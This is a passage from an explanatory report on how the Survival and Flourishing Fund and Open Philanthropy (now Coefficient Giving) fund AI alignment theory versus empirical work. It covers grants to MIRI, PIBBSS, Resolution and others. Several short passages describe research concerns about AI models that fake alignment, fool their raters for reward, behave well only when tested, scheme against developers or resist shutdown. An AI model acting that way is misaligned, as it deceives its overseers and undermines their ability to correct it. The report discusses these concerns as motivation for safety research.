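The named Main Track Recommenders in 2024 were Scott Alexander, a writer; Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus. Their Track gave nothing to MIRI or Eisenstat. Its biggest grants went to the Center for AI Safety and its political arm, and to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute. Irene Solaiman was on the Fairness Track in 2024 and 2025, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár joined her in 2025. That year, the Fairness Track gave nothing to any grantee in the theory table.

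Speculators sometimes favored theory more than the panels did. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had Speculation Grants of $260,000 in 2024 and $235,000 in 2025, while the panels recommended $53,000 and $85,000. Because a group is due the larger of the two sums, the institute was due $495,000 over the two years, compared with the panels' total of $138,000.

### Money that depended on other donors

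Of the $2.70 million recommended for MIRI, PIBBSS and ALTER in 2025, $2.41 million was in Matching Pledges and $295,000 was in Speculation Grants. Some of the $295,000 may also have been conditional, since SFF made $880,000 of the round's Speculation Grants subject to matching but did not name the recipients.

MIRI, ALTER and PIBBSS each chose to receive one dollar for each dollar they raised from outside donors. To collect its full pledge, MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 by the end of 2025. ALTER had to raise $22,000 by the end of March 2026, and PIBBSS $994,000 by the end of June. Some other applicants accepted much lower rates. FAR AI chose 25 cents on the dollar, so it had to raise about $2.9 million to collect $719,000.

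None of the grantees in the first row of the theory table had a listed pledge, so excluding the $8.83 million of listed pledges raises their share of the round to 6.5%. It lowers the share under the broadest definition of theory from 16.9% to 10.9%. If few grantees had met their targets, the round would have been smaller and the individual theorists' share of it larger.

SFF's simulation of a larger 2025 budget suggests that the panels had little interest in giving MIRI and PIBBSS more. With an extra $15 million, MIRI would have received another $160,000, compared with another $1.21 million for METR. PIBBSS does not appear among the recipients. ALTER would have gained $260,000, three times its actual recommendation, so the panels' low figure for ALTER partly reflects the number of stronger candidates.

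### The 2026 round

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million. It expected to announce the main round's recommendations in September and those of the three theme rounds by the end of November. The figures above stop at the 2025 round.

SFF tells applicants that its Recommenders change each time and may have different opinions, so past success does not guarantee another grant. MIRI's and PIBBSS's chances depend most on who the Freedom Track Recommenders are. The individual theorists had support from more of the panel in 2025, so losing any one Recommender would affect them less.

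## Why Open Philanthropy favoured empirical research, and where the funders disagree

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI far more money than SFF has, even though it publicly doubted the value of MIRI's research. Its four grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020 totalled about $14.6 million, while SFF has recommended about $2.2 million, not counting one grant from early 2020. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

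### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work hard to judge, so it organised a long review before making its first grant. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for review, all in agent foundations. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part as technical advisors. Two of them read each paper, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours studying whether MIRI's research agenda would make AI safer.

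The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. A draft by Vanessa Kosoy, whose work ALTER later supported, got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

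The advisors' doubts about the agenda's relevance were more damaging. Most did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. AI companies have since taken that route, so if the advisors were right, the case against agent foundations is stronger now than in 2016.

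Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, in August 2016 according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). It had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. One reason for the grant was that Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI's research might be wrong. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisors, was the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early and drawing researchers into the field. The grant was also partly meant to thank MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

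### Later grants to MIRI

A year later, Open Philanthropy committed $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. In this approach, an algorithm sets prices for mathematical statements as a betting market would. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. MIRI had not yet written up this result during the 2016 review, so the advisors had to judge it from a presentation.

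Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but it now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the work would prove extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because by then it had funded other groups in the field.

Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 for MIRI in 2019, according to Good Ventures. The largest grant, $7,703,750, followed in 2020. Open Philanthropy said its view of the pros and cons had hardly changed and a committee's combined judgments had determined the amount. According to MIRI (2020), $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and the grant and the rest of the 2019 money would cover about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years. The grants show that Open Philanthropy valued MIRI as an organisation, but they are weak evidence that it had come to favour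 agent foundations.

### The 2025 request for proposals

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, and more if enough good applications came in. It marked eight areas as favourites, seven of which involve experiments on existing models, such as searching for prompts that make a model break its developers' rules.

The eighth, estimating rare misbehaviour, is partly theoretical. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it, but users may give the model billions of inputs. Researchers therefore look for ways to estimate the probability of such rare failures from the model's internal workings.

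Inductive bias was another theoretical area, though not a favourite. It is the tendency of training to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A good theory of it might predict how often training produces an AI that only pretends to have the goals its developers want, the case Tallinn said scared him most.

Open Philanthropy held agent foundations to a higher standard. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), its guide to the 21 areas, it said that it might fund research on the nature of agency, but that the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It encouraged applicants with another option to take that instead, and admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It applied the same high standard to entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

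Open Philanthropy's general rule was to answer questions about today's models with experiments wherever possible. It made an exception for questions that experiments cannot settle, such as what a model would do on every possible input. It expected theory to become more necessary as models became more capable and their answers harder to trust. Theorists who studied training had to check that their assumptions held for real neural networks.

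Open Philanthropy also funded theory outside this programme. In November 2022 it recommended $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, at about the time SFF recommended $2.2 million for the same group. It gave $75,000 for a contest on how to design an AI that does not resist being switched off, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* shows that in May 2025 it recommended $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require. That is about as much as SFF recommended that year for the grantees who most clearly do theory.

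### A $160 million grant for theory and experiments

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a non-profit that combines theory with experiments. The $160 million grant exceeds the total of SFF's main rounds from 2019 to 2025. Resolution's founders come from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Timaeus, which SFF also funded. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that they launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Resolution said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million of the grant depends on its hiring and its need for computing power.

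Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, start an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Hemmadi (2026), writing for the Canadian news site The Logic, reported that the institute will develop methods for quantifying AI's risks.

Resolution's grant is at most 16% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, and part of it will pay for experiments. Theory received about 17% of SFF's 2025 round by the broadest definition. The two funders may therefore now give theory similar shares of their money, though Coefficient Giving gives it far more dollars. Both have also supported groups that do mainly empirical work, such as Redwood Research, which received an SFF grant in 2023 and for which Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million.

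The funders still differ in the kind of theory they support. Resolution's main subjects are how neural networks learn and how people could supervise AIs more capable than themselves. It also lists agent foundations among its areas of interest, along with the study of programs that can read each other's code, which is close to James Payor's work. But it has promised to cover only some of the areas on that list.

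### Can outsiders check the progress?

Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. Afterwards, MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable and suggested that the importance of its results might be hard to see from the papers alone. Donors have good reason to worry about research when outsiders can't tell whether it is succeeding.

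Logical induction is the best evidence in MIRI's favour. An expert with no evident stake in the work praised it highly, and Open Philanthropy changed its grant as a result. But the expert mainly settled a doubt about MIRI's technical quality, and most of the advisors' doubts about the research's usefulness remained.

Resolution's founders argue that theory is easier to check. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", because a proof lets researchers filter out false progress. Such a filter becomes more valuable as AI systems produce more results than people can read. But a valid proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions, and someone still has to judge whether those definitions and assumptions describe the real danger. The founders accept this, and say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

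Outsiders can check whether a theorem is correct much more easily than whether it matters. Experimenters have a similar problem, because a result that anyone can reproduce on today's models may not hold for more capable ones.

### From today's models to more capable ones

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors thought that safety research would work best in close contact with the latest machine learning, which MIRI's staff had very little experience with. In 2025, Open Philanthropy added that researchers who make models behave badly in the laboratory can prepare to catch such behaviour when it arises naturally. Experiments can also show that a safety method already fails, in which case nobody should rely on it for a stronger model.

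Open Philanthropy also gave a strong argument against relying on experiments alone. Most current safety techniques assume the AI cannot completely outsmart people. When developers reward a model for answers people approve of, a model that can fool its raters earns rewards for doing so. Running more of the same tests would also miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. RESI, a new institute whose leaders include cryptographers, argues that testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot show that whole classes of problems are absent.

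MIRI went further and doubted that people could align advanced AI without methods more principled than the machine learning of the time. But theorists also have to show that their results apply to real systems. In debate, a proposed training method, two AIs argue in front of a judge. A theorist might prove that honesty is the winning strategy when both sides play as well as possible. As Resolution's founders point out, this proof is useless if training never gets the AIs to play that well. They add that theorists have proved long-run safety guarantees for some learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. They hope to prove theorems under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training closer to those assumptions.

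This difficulty counts most against theories of ideal agents, which researchers can rarely test. Theories of how neural networks learn make predictions about existing models, so researchers can find out early when a theory is wrong.

### Is there enough time?

Basic research often takes years or decades to become useful. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this in 2025 but listed three ways alignment theory could still help: AI might take many years to become dangerous, society might deliberately slow its development, or AI assistants might speed up the research.

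Tallinn's campaign to restrain AI would give theorists more time, so it fits well with grants for research that progresses slowly. Unless AI development slows or the research becomes much faster, those grants look like a poor use of money by the reasoning that led MIRI to turn to policy.

Resolution is betting on AI assistants. Its founders cite the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025, which makes automated experiments feasible, and AI's recent progress in research mathematics. Their example of that progress is the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

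But an AI that can settle a clearly stated conjecture may still be bad at deciding which conjectures matter for safety. The founders say models do not yet match the judgment of the best human researchers, and that mistakes of judgment can be very hard to catch. They refer readers to Bowkis and colleagues' *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) for more on these problems. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AIs are not scheming against their developers.

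AI may help agent foundations less than other kinds of theory, because much of the work in agent foundations is finding the right definitions. Alignment research has already given complexity theorists precise conjectures that an AI could try to prove.

In 2016, the prospect of transformative AI within 20 years was an argument against funding MIRI's theory. Ten years later, Coefficient Giving thinks such AI may arrive within a few years, yet its largest safety grant went to a group that relies heavily on theory. Short timelines therefore do not always favour experiments over theory. If AI can speed up theoretical work enough, the best time to fund that work may be shortly before AI becomes dangerous.

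### Programme staff and changing panels

The funders differ partly because they choose grants differently. Coefficient Giving's staff decide what research the field needs, invite proposals, and sometimes help create new organisations. At least two programme officers on its technical safety team used to be researchers, according to a description of the team by MATS, a fellowship programme (*Coefficient Giving*). Jake Mendel worked at Apollo Research, and Max Nadeau studied the robustness and internal workings of machine learning models.

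Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 2025 list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. Its high bar for agent foundations may therefore partly reflect their expertise, and a team with more theorists might have judged the same applications differently.

SFF can fund an unusual theory if one Recommender is enthusiastic about it, so it does not need a shared research strategy. But the next panel may have no such Recommender, which makes support hard to predict. Open Philanthropy promised MIRI three years of support in 2017 and Aaronson three years in 2025. Theorists whose work takes years may need such stability as much as they need a sympathetic evaluator.

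Open Philanthropy has sometimes worked more like SFF, as when it let a committee set the size of MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants.

Coefficient Giving also has too few people to investigate grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post about its hiring, one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Many small grants to individual theorists would take a lot of staff time and move little money. Resolution's grant partly avoids this problem because it includes a small budget for funding outside research, and Resolution's staff know the theory better than most grantmakers do.

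### Paying for what the larger funder leaves out

Even a donor who thinks experiments are more valuable can have a good reason to fund theory. The marginal value formula that SFF's Recommenders use shows why. In an invented example, the first dollar to an empirical group is worth 10 and the first dollar to a theory group is worth 6, and each group could use up to $1 million. If a larger funder has already given the empirical group $700,000, the next dollar to it is worth

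10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3.

The next dollar to the theory group is still worth 6, so a small donor should choose theory.

The objection is that the 6 may be too high. If a larger funder has studied the theory group carefully and turned it down, that is some evidence that the work is poor. This evidence is fairly weak for agent foundations, because Open Philanthropy said that its 2016 verdict was uncertain and that it might lack the expertise to judge. It even gave MIRI's difficulty in attracting traditional funding as a reason to support MIRI.

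A stronger objection by 2026 is that other funders have started to pay for theory. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total had reached £27 million and that the institute had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and other fields. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. The institute has also asked researchers to study which training choices make a model more likely to behave helpfully or deceptively. This is close to the theoretical work that Open Philanthropy requested.

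The project's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several public bodies. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support independent research and "conceptual approaches" outside the leading AI companies.

If such donors gave the theory group in the example $600,000, the next dollar to it would be worth 6 × (1 − 0.6) = 2.4, and the small donor should switch to the empirical group. Real grants are harder to compare, because much of the new money is for theories of learning, incentives and oversight. That money does little for someone like Sam Eisenstat, who studies how minds form concepts, unless one of these programmes widens its scope.

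There is also a gap in training. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that recruiting experienced researchers will leave fewer opportunities for beginners. Fellowships like those of PIBBSS could help fill that gap. A smaller funder can still find neglected work in agent foundations and in training new theorists, but it can no longer assume that theory in general lacks money.
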